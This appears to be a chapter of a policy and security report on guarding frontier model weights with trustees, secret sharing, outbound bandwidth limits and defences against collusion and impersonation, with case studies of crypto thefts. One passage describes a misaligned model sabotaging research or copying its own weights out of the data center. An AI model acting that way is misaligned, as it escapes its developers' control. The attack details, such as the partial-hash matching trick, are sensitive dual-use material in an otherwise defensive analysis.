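### How long a slow connection delays a thief

A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a data center can send out answers through a connection that is too slow for stealing the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit on everything that leaves the machines with access to the weights, so that it still applies if a thief takes over the software undetected.

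The draft leaves the exact limit to each organization. The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed, and Kimi K3's download contains about 12.5 trillion bits. The last column assumes that a token of text takes four bytes.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1.56 terabytes | Text the connection can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
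| 10 megabits per second | 14 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 144 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 4 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would interrupt normal service and attract attention. A thief who hid the weights in a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. But if a project ran the same model at ten sites with separate limits, a thief with access to all ten could take a different part of the file from each, reducing 144 days to about 14. The trustees should therefore set one limit for all sites combined.

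A tight limit suits internal research better than a public service with millions of users. Developers can save capacity by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's much longer reasoning inside, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. They cannot easily combine a tight limit with the joint site described above, because a token's activations are about 4,000 times as large as its text. A thief who controlled the 130-gigabit link could send out all of Kimi K3 in about a minute and a half.

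The limit works against a thief who has broken in over the network, but it does little against a host government, which can remove the limiting device or carry the disks out of the building.

The model itself could also steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as an insider threat because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. Key shares do not protect against this, because a model can act only while it is running, and by then the trustees have already released it. An outbound limit would slow its attempt to copy itself but would not prevent sabotage inside the data center. The current draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models, though many of its defenses against spies would also apply to them.

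### One-time and continuing vetoes

Plain secret sharing gives the trustees a one-time veto. They can refuse to release the weights, but they have no say afterwards. With a continuing veto, the model can run only while they cooperate.

| Measure | Veto after release | Main cost | What the trustees still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key release | None | Almost nothing | The recipient |
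| Attested release with renewal | Continuing, unless someone breaks the chips | Under 7% of speed in cited benchmarks | Chip makers, approved software, whoever has the machines |
| Splitting the layers | Continuing, until someone rebuilds the missing part | Network delay for each token | That rebuilding is expensive |
| Secure computation | Continuing | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | That too few parties conspire to restore the weights |
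| Joint site | Continuing, but weaker with use | Network delay and heavy traffic | That the host cannot imitate the missing layers |
| Outbound limit | None, but it delays theft | Less output | Whoever controls the building |

A continuing veto through daily renewal also means that the model stops if trustees stop responding, whereas after a one-time release it would keep running. Four founders out of nine could shut down a service that hospitals depend on, either deliberately or because they lost their connection. A longer renewal period would reduce this risk, but it would also give a government that had seized the data centers more time to attack the chips before the authorization expired.

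Secure computation is the only measure in the table that would reliably stop the host country, provided that founders outside it held enough shares, but it is much too slow. Attested release with renewal is practical and would probably stop a company or a careless official. The founders should expect it to delay, at most, a government that holds the machines.

They should therefore treat approving a data center as a permanent decision about its country. Before the first release, they can insist that the most capable versions run only in countries whose governments they would accept having a copy. They can also make sure that enough computing power is in other countries. If the United States then seized its half, any six of the other eight founders could still decrypt a backup and run the model themselves.

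## Collusion, and trustees who fail together

Any six founders who could recover a backup after an American seizure could also decrypt it when the United States had done nothing wrong. Shamir's scheme, like every threshold scheme, lets any large enough group of trustees recover the secret, whether they are following the rules or conspiring.

Trustees may collude by knowingly combining their shares without a valid request. They may also fail together unintentionally when one cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, exposes several shares at once.

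### What independence is worth

Suppose that each of n trustees has the same probability p of losing its share to an attacker over some period, and that one loss makes no other more likely. The probability that the attacker gets at least t shares is then

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trustees out of n. Take nine trustees, a threshold of six and a 10% risk for each. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. There are 84 ways to choose six trustees, so the first term is 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, or about 0.0061%. The terms for seven, eight and nine trustees bring the total to 0.0064%, or about one in 15,600.

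Now suppose that five of the nine form a bloc that falls as a whole, again with a probability of 10%, while the other four remain independent. An attacker who takes the bloc needs only one more share:

0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 3.4%

That is more than 500 times the earlier figure, although each trustee is exactly as secure as before.

Five trustees who always fail together are an extreme case, but a much weaker link also raises the risk of theft considerably. If a shared cause compromises all five only 1% of the time, and all nine trustees otherwise fail independently at 10%, the chance of theft is still 0.35%, over 50 times the figure for fully independent trustees. Better security at each trustee also helps less when trustees fail together. Halving each trustee's risk to 5% cuts the chance of theft by a factor of about 56 if all nine are independent, but by a factor of less than four if five of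 them always fail together.

Five of Forethought's nine founders, the United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, could form such a bloc, and they would need only one more founder to reach the threshold of six. Forethought chose the five partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which would make the project easier to run. But those arrangements also give officials in the five countries years of practice in working together secretly. The 3.4% shows why the number of founders is a poor measure of safety, though it is not an estimate for these five countries, which have separate governments and often disagree.

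A second bloc could form against the United States. Forethought suggests that the other democracies negotiate as a coalition to be a stronger check on American power. If all eight joined, they would have two more shares than they need to decrypt the weights.

### Attacks that spread through shared trustees

The formula covers one secret with its own trustees. In a real recovery service, the same person may be a trustee for dozens of friends, and each captured account helps the attacker capture others. Gong and Wang called this a forest fire attack and calculated how far it could spread through three social networks.

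In their model, the attacker starts with 1,000 captured accounts and makes ten rounds of attempts on all the others. Each user has five trustees and a threshold of three. If the attacker already controls three of a user's trustees, the attacker captures that account immediately. Otherwise the attacker can impersonate the user in messages to the remaining trustees, each of whom gives up a code 5% of the time, a rate taken from the Hotmail study.

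| Network | Users with at least ten friends | Accounts captured | As a share of those users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 233,067 | About 190,000 | 82% |
| Google+ | 3,144,370 | About 660,000 | 21% |
| Twitter | 4,540,483 | About 3,760,000 | 83% |

These totals come from assumptions that favor the attacker. Everyone with at least ten friends uses the service, the attacker knows who everyone's trustees are, and no victim ever gets an account back. The first 1,000 victims are the people who serve as trustees most often, and users choose as trustees the friends with whom they share the most friends. But even when the first 1,000 victims on Twitter were chosen at random, the attack led to 65 to 80 times as many compromised accounts. Impersonation contributed surprisingly little. In some of the Flickr settings, an attacker who sent no false messages still captured 75% to 80% as many accounts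 as one who did, because captured trustees were enough to take over most of those accounts.

The best defense was to stop popular people from serving as trustees for too many users. Gong and Wang had the service assign each user the friends who were then trustees for the fewest others. In one Twitter setting, this cut the number of captured accounts by a factor of 53, which would leave about 71,000 of the 3.76 million. With that rule in place, raising the threshold from three to four out of five trustees cut the number by roughly another factor of ten. Raising it to five made little further difference.

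Something similar could happen to AI models if a handful of institutions became the usual trustees for all of them. Suppose the same nine institutions hold shares for 20 models. An attacker who breaks into six of them can open all 20. If the developers instead draw nine trustees for each model at random from a pool of 30, an attacker can still open one model by breaking into six of its trustees, but the chance that those six can also open any other given model is only about one in 7,000. Finding 30 institutions that can resist a state is difficult, though, and a developer that accepts weak trustees to spread the load may end up worse off.

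The chain reaction mostly doesn't carry over to AI models, because a stolen model holds nobody's shares, while a captured Twitter account is also a trustee for other accounts. It could carry over if developers act as trustees for each other, because an intruder who gets deep enough into one company to steal its model may also find its shares of its rivals' keys. The 5% rate is also weak evidence about institutions, which should have stricter procedures than a friend reading email. Models are worse off than accounts in one respect, because a developer can't recover a stolen model. In the simulations, the damage fell by a factor of ten when about 40% of victims recovered their accounts in each round.

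### Ronin: nine validators and one careless permission

The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge shows how a threshold can shrink without anyone changing it. Players of the online game Axie Infinity used the bridge to move cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the game's own network. Nine servers called validators guarded it under a multisignature arrangement, in which each validator had its own key and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

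The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organization connected with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO let the company sign on its behalf. According to Sky Mavis' *Community Alert* (2022), the arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

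*Back to Building*, Sky Mavis' account of the investigation, explains that attackers deceived one of the company's employees with targeted messages and used that person's access to enter its systems. This gave them control of four validators. They then used the forgotten permission to get Axie DAO's signature from inside Sky Mavis. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI valued the stolen ether at $620 million and attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

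If nine validators each had the illustrative 10% risk and failed independently, a system with a threshold of five would fail about 0.09% of the time. Ronin's real risk was that of a break-in at Sky Mavis, which on the same assumption was 10%, over 100 times higher.

Sky Mavis said the root cause was the small number of validators, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if they belong to different organizations. If Sky Mavis had run most of the 100, thieves could still have obtained enough signatures by compromising that one company. Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the network, and raised it to eight after the theft. A threshold of eight would have stopped these attackers, who had five signatures, but it also lets any two validators block a withdrawal. Blockworks' *Following Hack,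 Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security* quotes the company's admission that it "made some trade-offs" while racing for mainstream adoption.

None of the validators colluded. A model's trustee could make the same mistake as Axie DAO if, for example, a ministry let another government's technicians manage its vault during a busy month and forgot to remove their access. A treaty would still count the ministry as one of nine separate trustees. After the theft, Sky Mavis could promise to repay its users, with help from a $150 million funding round, but a developer has no comparable way to make up for the loss of a model.

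### Why trustees of a model have more to gain

Ruth's brother has little reason to conspire, because he would risk his relationship with his sister and nobody is offering to buy her photographs. A frontier model has plenty of potential buyers, and many of its trustees could use it themselves.

Each trustee's gain also doesn't shrink as more join the conspiracy, because six trustees who steal a model can each keep a full copy, whereas they would have to divide stolen money. If the model were close to AGI, a government might think its security depended on having a copy, especially if it expected the other founders to take one.

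The main practical obstacle to collusion is recruitment. Suppose each person an organizer approaches has a 20% chance of reporting the plan and otherwise joins. An organizer who has to recruit five others succeeds about a third of the time, while one who starts with a bloc of five and needs one more member succeeds 80% of the time. The organizer may also need fewer or more junior people than the treaty suggests, because the security of a government's share depends on the loyalty of the officials who can use it.

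Once the conspirators have agreed, they can restore the key on an offline laptop without filing a request or notifying the other trustees. Someone who later finds the key in a thief's possession can't tell which trustees restored it, because different groups can restore the same key. In the earlier example with five trustees, trustees 1, 3 and 5 restored the key 11, and so did trustees 2, 3 and 4.

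The conspirators can even frame innocent trustees. Trustees 1, 3 and 5 can together draw the whole curve, so they can calculate that trustee 2's share is 3 and trustee 4's is 1. They could sell those two shares with one of their own, and the evidence would point mainly at trustees 2 and 4. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem make the same point about threshold decryption in general, and call the sale of a jointly made key a "risk-free profit" because the key reveals nothing about the sellers.

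### Tracing shares that trustees sell

Traceable secret sharing tries to add the missing risk of being caught. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022) proposed it so that the owner of a secret could prove to a judge that a particular trustee had leaked a share. Later work usually models the leak as a "reconstruction box", a program that has some trustees' shares hidden inside and outputs the secret when the buyer adds enough further shares.

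An investigator can trace such a box to the trustees who sold it by testing it with different shares. Suppose the threshold is three and trustees 1 and 3 sell a box containing their shares. The box works when the investigator feeds it trustee 5's share, because it then has three different shares. It fails when given trustee 1's share, because it already contains that share and still has only two, which implicates trustee 1. Real schemes use specially designed shares and many queries, because some boxes fail at random or are designed to recognize tests.

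Tracing works only against groups too small to open the secret themselves. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) notes that a group that reaches the threshold can leak the secret directly, leaving nothing useful to trace. In Forethought's plan, traceable shares might expose five founders who sold a box to a buyer who held a sixth share, but they would not expose six founders who opened the weights together.

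Even for small groups, the guarantees are weaker than they first appeared. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, found that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all previous schemes. They offer stronger guarantees, which also work for rules more complicated than a plain threshold, such as a two-layer split between companies and governments. A box that stores earlier queries is even harder to trace, and Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, proved an impossibility result for such boxes.

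Boneh, Partap and Rotem addressed collusion by larger groups. In their threshold decryption schemes, if t or more trustees build a decoder, an investigator can identify at least one of them by giving the decoder specially prepared encrypted messages. Most such schemes identify only one traitor. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) reports that existing techniques can identify nearly all of them only if the encrypted messages grow with the threshold. Larger messages are a serious burden for a network with thousands of participants but hardly matter for nine founders protecting one short file key.

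The more basic problem is that conspirators can offer to decrypt files for the buyer instead of selling a decoder, and shut down as soon as a request looks like a test. Boneh, Partap and Rotem think many buyers would dislike this, because the sellers see the decrypted data first and could exploit it, which would ruin the purchase in a sealed-bid auction, for example. A buyer of model weights has less reason to mind, since the model works just as well if the sellers keep a copy.

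Traceable Contributory Secret Sharing (TCSS) is a proposal aimed specifically at AI models. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of it, gives the example of three hospitals and a cloud provider that jointly run a cancer-diagnosis model. They generate the key together, without a dealer. If a pirate version of the service appears online, an auditor queries it and produces a proof of who leaked, which anyone can check. According to the summary, about 62 queries would be enough to trace ten traitors through a pirate service that answers correctly 60% of the time.

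TCSS is of little use once conspirators have decrypted the weights, because they can then throw away the leaked shares and run the model like any other. The model's answers don't depend on whose shares were used, so they can't show who leaked them. Tracing can therefore identify some conspirators afterwards, if a whistleblower or investigator obtains the right evidence, but it prevents collusion only by deterring potential sellers.

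### Marking the weights themselves

A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a model's weights, so that an investigator who finds a stolen copy could tell where it came from. *BlackCATT* (2026) warns that the standard way of embedding such marks is vulnerable to recipients who combine their copies. *ZK-Trace* (2026) tested a more resistant method, partly on models that detect interference with satellite navigation. The method traced every group of two or three colluding recipients. With groups of five, it succeeded 70% of the time on the navigation task and 20% on an image task, and it never flagged an innocent participant.

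This doesn't directly help with trustees, who all hold shares of the key to the same file. But a small group could give each possible quorum its own file. With nine founders and a threshold of six, there are 84 quorums. The developer would make 84 marked copies and encrypt each so that it opens only with the shares of all six members of its quorum. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the copies would take up 131 terabytes, which is affordable. Six conspirators could open only their own copy, and if they leaked it, its mark would point to all six.

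Seven conspirators, however, could open seven copies and combine them to try to blur the marks, and even six might remove a mark by training the model further. Each approved data center would also need its own extra mark. Otherwise, if a thief stole a copy from a data center, the mark on it would point to the six founders who had properly approved its release. Like traceable shares, marks identify the culprits only after the weights have leaked.

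### Paying conspirators to betray each other

In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues assume that nobody can observe how trustees collude. Their first mechanism rewards the first trustee to prove knowledge of the secret and fines everyone else. If two members of a planned conspiracy care about money, each has to fear that the other will report first. The slower one expects a fine and so refuses to join.

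If the trustees assemble the private key at every release, the recipient can prove knowledge of it without having done anything wrong. With threshold decryption, nobody should ever know the complete key, so such a proof is good evidence of collusion.

With a threshold of six, the mechanism can tolerate up to four trustees who would conspire regardless of the fine. If there are five, a sixth trustee can join them, report the collusion first and collect the reward, while the three innocent trustees are fined along with the rest. Gong, Kate and colleagues describe the situation as hopeless once the number of malicious trustees reaches the threshold, because they can then restore the secret at will.

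Innocent trustees suffer because any six trustees could have colluded. Gong, Kate and colleagues can protect them by letting fewer groups restore the secret. In one example with seven trustees, only seven of the 35 possible groups of three can do so. Any two trustees belong to exactly one of these seven groups, so two confessions identify the third conspirator. The drawback is that three absent trustees can block a recovery, whereas blocking a plain three-of-seven threshold would take five. In this small example, a single trustee who ignores the fines is also enough to undo the deterrent.

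Unlike tracing, fines can prevent collusion if they are large enough. Suppose a copy of a model saves a trustee the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the chance of punishment is 50%. The fine then has to exceed $156 million. A company could deposit that much in advance, but probably no fine would deter a government that believes it is acquiring AGI.

Governments could threaten each other with different penalties. Forethought proposes excluding countries that break the project's rules from trade in AI, and the founders could apply the same penalty to one of their own. But six conspiring founders would make up two thirds of the countries responsible for enforcing it.

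### What a public log can record

Ronin's withdrawals were on a public ledger, but Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft. It had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, and found out only when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The signatures let the company confirm which five validators had approved the withdrawals, but the thieves had used those validators' keys, so the signatures identified only the victims.

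Stealing cryptocurrency leaves signatures on the ledger, but trustees who collude to decrypt weights in private leave no record. A log of approved releases therefore shows when someone misuses the official procedure, but not when trustees bypass it.

Trustees could make the log harder to avoid by keeping their shares in sealed hardware that works only after a request has appeared in the log. The trustees would not know their own shares, so an official couldn't copy one onto a laptop. The waiting period would give honest trustees time to object. This comes closer to prevention than any tracing scheme does, at least against dishonest officials and companies, but a government that wants to cheat can take its own hardware apart.

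### Choosing trustees who will not fail together

Many designs avoid the problem by assuming that rivals won't collude. *Round-Efficient Secure Inference Based on Masked Secret Sharing for Quantized Neural Network* splits a model's calculations among three servers and suggests that Amazon, Alibaba and Google could run them, because collusion would damage their reputations. Concern for reputation is a reasonable motive to consider, but it deters only collusion that someone is likely to discover.

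Three developers that compete fiercely with each other might still collude to copy a fourth company's model. Rivalry among trustees prevents collusion only if enough of them would lose something if the weights leaked. With nine trustees and a threshold of six, at least four must be unwilling to collude. For those four seats, a developer could look for a government that expects the model to be used against it, or an insurer that would have to pay for the damage. Requiring a secret from the developer as well would give it a veto over recovery. That is acceptable for its own backups, but it defeats the purpose if the founders need the model after someone has seized the company, because that person would control the veto.

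If the founders can't avoid a bloc, they can design the rule to account for it. The table uses the same assumptions as before: the Five Eyes countries have a 10% chance of failing together, and each of the other four founders has an independent 10% chance of failing.

| Shares needed | Chance of a theft | Smallest group that can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 3.4% | Any four founders |
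| Any seven of nine | 0.52% | Any three |
| Any eight of nine | 0.037% | Any two |
| Three of the five, plus three of the other four | 0.037% | Two of the other four |

The two-layer rule in the last row protects against the bloc as well as a threshold of eight does, but needs only six founders to agree. Six pairs of founders could cause a deadlock under this rule, compared with 36 under the threshold of eight. The United States might object that the Netherlands and Germany could together stop a release.

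Such a rule handles only the connections that its drafters know about. Nine otherwise unconnected governments might all store their shares in the same company's hardware. If a flaw in that product has a 1% chance of exposing every share, the chance of a theft is at least 1%, even if all nine shares are required. If the founders instead use three unrelated products, with three founders on each and the same 1% risk per product, the chance under the six-of-nine rule drops to about 0.08%, including each founder's separate 10% risk. The founders should therefore find out who makes each trustee's hardware and software, who employs its administrators, and who else has permission to act for it. They should repeat the check regularly, since Axie DAO's permission was only four months old when the thieves used it.

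## Deceiving honest trustees

An honest trustee may still help a thief by mistake. An impostor can pretend to be the person entitled to make the request, which defeats the check on identity. A real officer of the developer can give a false reason, which defeats the check on the request's purpose. An attacker can also tamper with the trustee's screen so that it displays a proper request while the trustee signs a different one, which defeats the approval record even if the trustee reads the screen carefully.

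### The 2017 Facebook scam

In October 2017, the digital rights group Access Now warned of a scam that exploited Facebook's Trusted Contacts feature. The attacker took over one person's account and messaged that person's friends, telling them they were among the sender's Trusted Contacts and would soon receive a recovery code. The attacker then clicked "I forgot my password" for a friend's own account, and Facebook sent that friend a code. Friends who passed the code on lost their accounts, which the attacker used to approach more people. Most of the reports came from activists and human rights defenders in the Middle East and North Africa.

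The scam bypassed the real feature, in which the owner needed three codes that trustees fetched themselves. The attacker needed only one code, from someone who had never learned the procedure. A model's trustees could fall for a similar scam. An official who thinks she is helping a developer restore its model might install "recovery software" or read out a login code, giving the attacker access to her own ministry's systems.

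The messages also came from a friend's real account, so anyone who replied to verify the request reached the attacker. Access Now advised people to check by phone or in person.

### Cloned voices and faces

Calling the friend is still good advice, but recognizing a voice is now much weaker evidence of who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. Another 300 listeners, who knew they were listening for fakes,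 correctly classified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged two recordings of one person to be the same speaker 69% of the time, compared with 59% for a real recording and a clone, and 26% for two different people of the same sex with a similar age and accent.

In these figures, listeners were 2.7 times as likely to answer "same" for the real speaker as for someone else speaking naturally, but only about 1.2 times as likely as for a clone. The medians in the 2025 study also give a ratio of about 1.2 between the real speaker and a clone. So if Ruth's brother thinks he recognizes her voice, he has fair evidence that the speaker isn't Carl using his own voice, but almost none that it isn't Carl using a clone of hers.

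Trustees who become more suspicious will also turn away genuine callers. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people on real speech and the output of 138 speech systems. Listeners caught 71% of the fakes, about the same share as in a 2021 study, but only 61% of those from commercial services. They recognized real speech as real 64% of the time, down from 73% in the 2021 study. Detection software was right 94.5% of the time, though it often fails on speech systems that are new to it.

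A forensic expert may not help either. According to *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), examiners normally assess how well a recording matches a known speaker, so they can find strong support for the conclusion that a good clone is that speaker's voice.

Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers personally. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that partners and friends might notice what strangers miss, but the little evidence on familiar voices is discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people recognized the clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time. Officials who have met a developer's executives a few times probably know their voices no better.

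The evidence on video is more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite accuracy rates ranging from slightly better than chance to over 80% for political speeches. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies that put accuracy across all media at 55.5%. They also cite a February 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

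The listening experiments used recordings. On a live call, a trustee can ask about a birthday dinner, as Ruth's friend did, but the caller can also hurry or flatter the trustee. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came slightly closer to real conditions by using the opening lines of scam calls. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, often with moderate or high confidence. The exact rate means little because the study had only 22 participants and used generic voices instead of clones.

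### Three of five trustees, and one story for all of them

Take the 5% success rate per trustee from 2009, which Gong and Wang also used. If Ruth's five trustees make their mistakes independently, Carl gets at least three shares with probability

C(5, 3) × 0.05³ × 0.95² + C(5, 4) × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

or about once in 860 attempts. If he has already compromised one trustee, he needs two of the other four, and his chance is 1.4%. If he has compromised two, he needs only one of the other three:

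1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Each trustee he compromises in advance therefore makes him at least ten times as likely to succeed. The 5% may be too low for a caller with a cloned voice. Nobody has measured that rate, but at 30% per trustee, Carl would succeed 16% of the time without compromising anyone first.

The formula works best when trustees rely on separate knowledge. Ruth's brother knows her voice and her friend remembers the dinner, so Carl has to fool each of them in a different way. The formula fails when he can tell everyone the same story, because a story that fools one trustee will probably fool the others.

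Suppose that one attack in 20 uses an excellent story, which convinces each trustee 80% of the time, and that the rest use poor stories, which work about 1% of the time. Each trustee still gives in to about 5% of attacks, but the attacker now gets three of five shares in 4.7% of attacks, about 40 times as often as before. Adding trustees barely helps if they all hear the same story. Nine trustees with a threshold of six would fail in 4.6% of attacks, compared with about one in 870,000 if they were independent.

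A larger group helps if one doubter can warn the rest. If each of nine trustees has a 20% chance of seeing through a convincing story, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. The founders of a shared project could let any trustee pause a release for two days to explain a suspicion to the others. The pause would give a single trustee less power than a veto, but a better chance of being heard.

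### The right person with the wrong reason

Suppose a developer's head of security asks for a backup to restore a service after a fire, but really wants to remove the model's safeguards. She signs the request with her own key, answers when the trustees call her back, and would pass any identity check in person.

She might be sincere, if someone has deceived her. The finance worker who paid out $25 million was presumably entitled to make payments, so checking the worker's identity would have revealed nothing wrong. An attacker who can't fool nine trustees could try to fool one officer they all trust.

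Trustees therefore need independent evidence that the requester's stated reason is true. They can easily confirm a fire by asking the fire service or sending someone to look at the building. "Safety testing" is harder to confirm, so the trustees have to send people to watch or restrict what the receiving machines can do.

### Bybit: what the signers saw and what they signed

On February 21, 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The money was in a multisignature wallet that needed approval from at least three of Bybit's signers. The hackers got the rightful holders to sign, whereas the thieves at Ronin had taken control of the validators' keys.

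The signers managed the wallet through a website run by Safe, the wallet's developer. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe's account of the break-in. On February 4, a Safe developer downloaded a malicious project, probably after being tricked by the attackers. The attackers then hijacked the developer's login sessions. The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, traced the theft to code the attackers had inserted into Safe's website. A second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions, according to DL News.

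*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the code worked. The website behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved a transaction, the code saved a copy, substituted a different transaction, and sent that to the signer's wallet for a signature. It then restored the original, so the website showed no sign of the switch.

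The signers believed they were making a routine transfer from an offline wallet to one that Bybit used more often. Rivas and colleagues infer that the website displayed that transfer. The signers' own wallets would have displayed the substituted transaction, but mostly as long strings of characters. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. He later said the transaction had been "masked", according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device.

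They signed an instruction that resembled a transfer of zero tokens, but its operation type was 1 instead of 0. A 0 makes the wallet call another program, which can't alter the wallet's settings, whereas a 1 makes the wallet run that program's code as if it were its own. The attackers' program changed the address where the wallet looks up its rules, so that it pointed to rules they had written. Those rules let them empty the wallet of 401,347 ether and other assets.

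A signer who read every field might have noticed the 1. But Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on January 14, so even a careful signer might have let it pass.

All the signers depended on the same website, so requiring three signatures gave little more protection than requiring one. The Block reported that Radiant, a cryptocurrency lending service, had already lost $50 million to the same trick, when its developers' infected laptops displayed a familiar Safe page while the developers signed something else.

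### Drift: approvals collected in advance

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could change its most important settings. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*, the attackers induced members to sign transactions that looked routine but secretly authorized administrative actions. They used durable nonces, which stop a signed transaction from expiring.

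Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* describes impostors who had complete employment histories and professional networks, and who discussed a business partnership with Drift through February and March. Some of them met Drift's staff in person. Drift says these people were not North Korean, which suggests that the attackers used go-betweens.

The attackers also infected at least two Drift contributors' devices. Nexus Mutual says they obtained the approvals through these devices, while TRM Labs emphasizes persuasion, so it is unclear what the signers saw. In a statement reported by The Record, Drift blamed the pre-signed transactions and a compromise of its approval process.

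The attackers had approvals from two members of Drift's council by March 23. On March 27, Drift reorganized the council and removed the delay between approval and execution. Security Affairs' *North Korea–linked hackers drain $285M from Drift in sophisticated attack* says the attackers appear to have regained access to two signers by March 30. Two days later they took over the council's powers, listed a worthless token of their own as collateral, and raised the withdrawal limits. They then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

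An approval that never expires is nearly as useful to a thief as a stolen share, because the thief can keep it until the right moment. If the signatures had expired after a day, the attackers would have had to obtain them again just before the theft. A delay before execution would have given Drift time to notice and cancel.

### What a trustee of a model can inspect

Model weights are harder for a trustee to check than a payment, which has an amount and a recipient. The weights are trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the file is the approved model or a version without safeguards. The trustee has to rely on the file's hash, an evaluation report, and the developer's account of the purpose.

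A common type of hash is 64 characters long, and a busy official may compare only the first four and the last four. An attacker can match those eight characters by trying about 4.3 billion variants of a file. Even if the file is 1.56 terabytes, the attacker can leave all but the last few numbers unchanged and process the unchanged part only once. A single graphics card could then finish within seconds. Software should therefore compare all 64 characters, on a device that the developer doesn't control.

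An evaluation report may be accurate but describe a different file from the one the trustees are considering. The report should include the hash of the model that the evaluators tested and list the filters that were running during the tests. The trustees should get the report directly from the evaluators.

The developer's stated purpose is the easiest part of a request to fake, especially when the request has a deadline. If a caller says hospitals have lost a service they depend on, a trustee may feel irresponsible taking an afternoon to check. Access Now warned Facebook users about urgent, unexpected messages for the same reason.

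### Defences, and how much time they take

The delays in the table are rough estimates for trustees in nine countries.

| Defence | What it mainly protects against | Delay for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Independent display and checking software | False displays | Minutes |
| Call-back through an agreed channel | Impostors | An hour, or a day across time zones |
| Meeting in person | Impostors with cloned voices or faces | Two days to a week |
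| Waiting period | Deceptions that someone can uncover in time | Its full length, such as 14 days |
| Rehearsed refusals | Approval out of habit or deference | None |
| Technical staff of the trustee's own | False reasons and misleading reports | Days for a known model, weeks for a new one |

Independent software would have been the most direct defense against the Bybit attack. Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that show users a readable version of what they are signing. They also suggest a simpler wallet that can't run arbitrary code, and an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. A model's trustees could use a separate device that accepts only a few types of request and displays each in plain words. As with their hardware, the trustees shouldn't all use the same program, because one corrupted update could then deceive them all.

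Call-backs work only if the trustee uses contact details exchanged in advance and ignores any in the request. During the call, both sides can read out a short code that their devices calculate from the full approval record. If someone has altered the record in transit, the codes won't match. Officers should sign every request with a hardware key, so that a cloned voice is not enough on its own. An impostor would then probably claim to have lost the key and ask to register a new one, so trustees should treat that request as seriously as a request to release the weights.

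**Meetings in person** defeat cloned voices and faces, but Drift's attackers were willing to send people to meetings. A trustee can confirm that they are meeting the same person as last year, but not who else is paying that person. Meeting is worth the travel for replacing a lost key or approving publication, but it is usually too slow for restoring a service.

A waiting period helps only if someone investigates during it. Drift's attackers appear to have held usable approvals for two days before the theft, and nobody noticed. At least one trustee should use the time to check the facts with people outside the developer.

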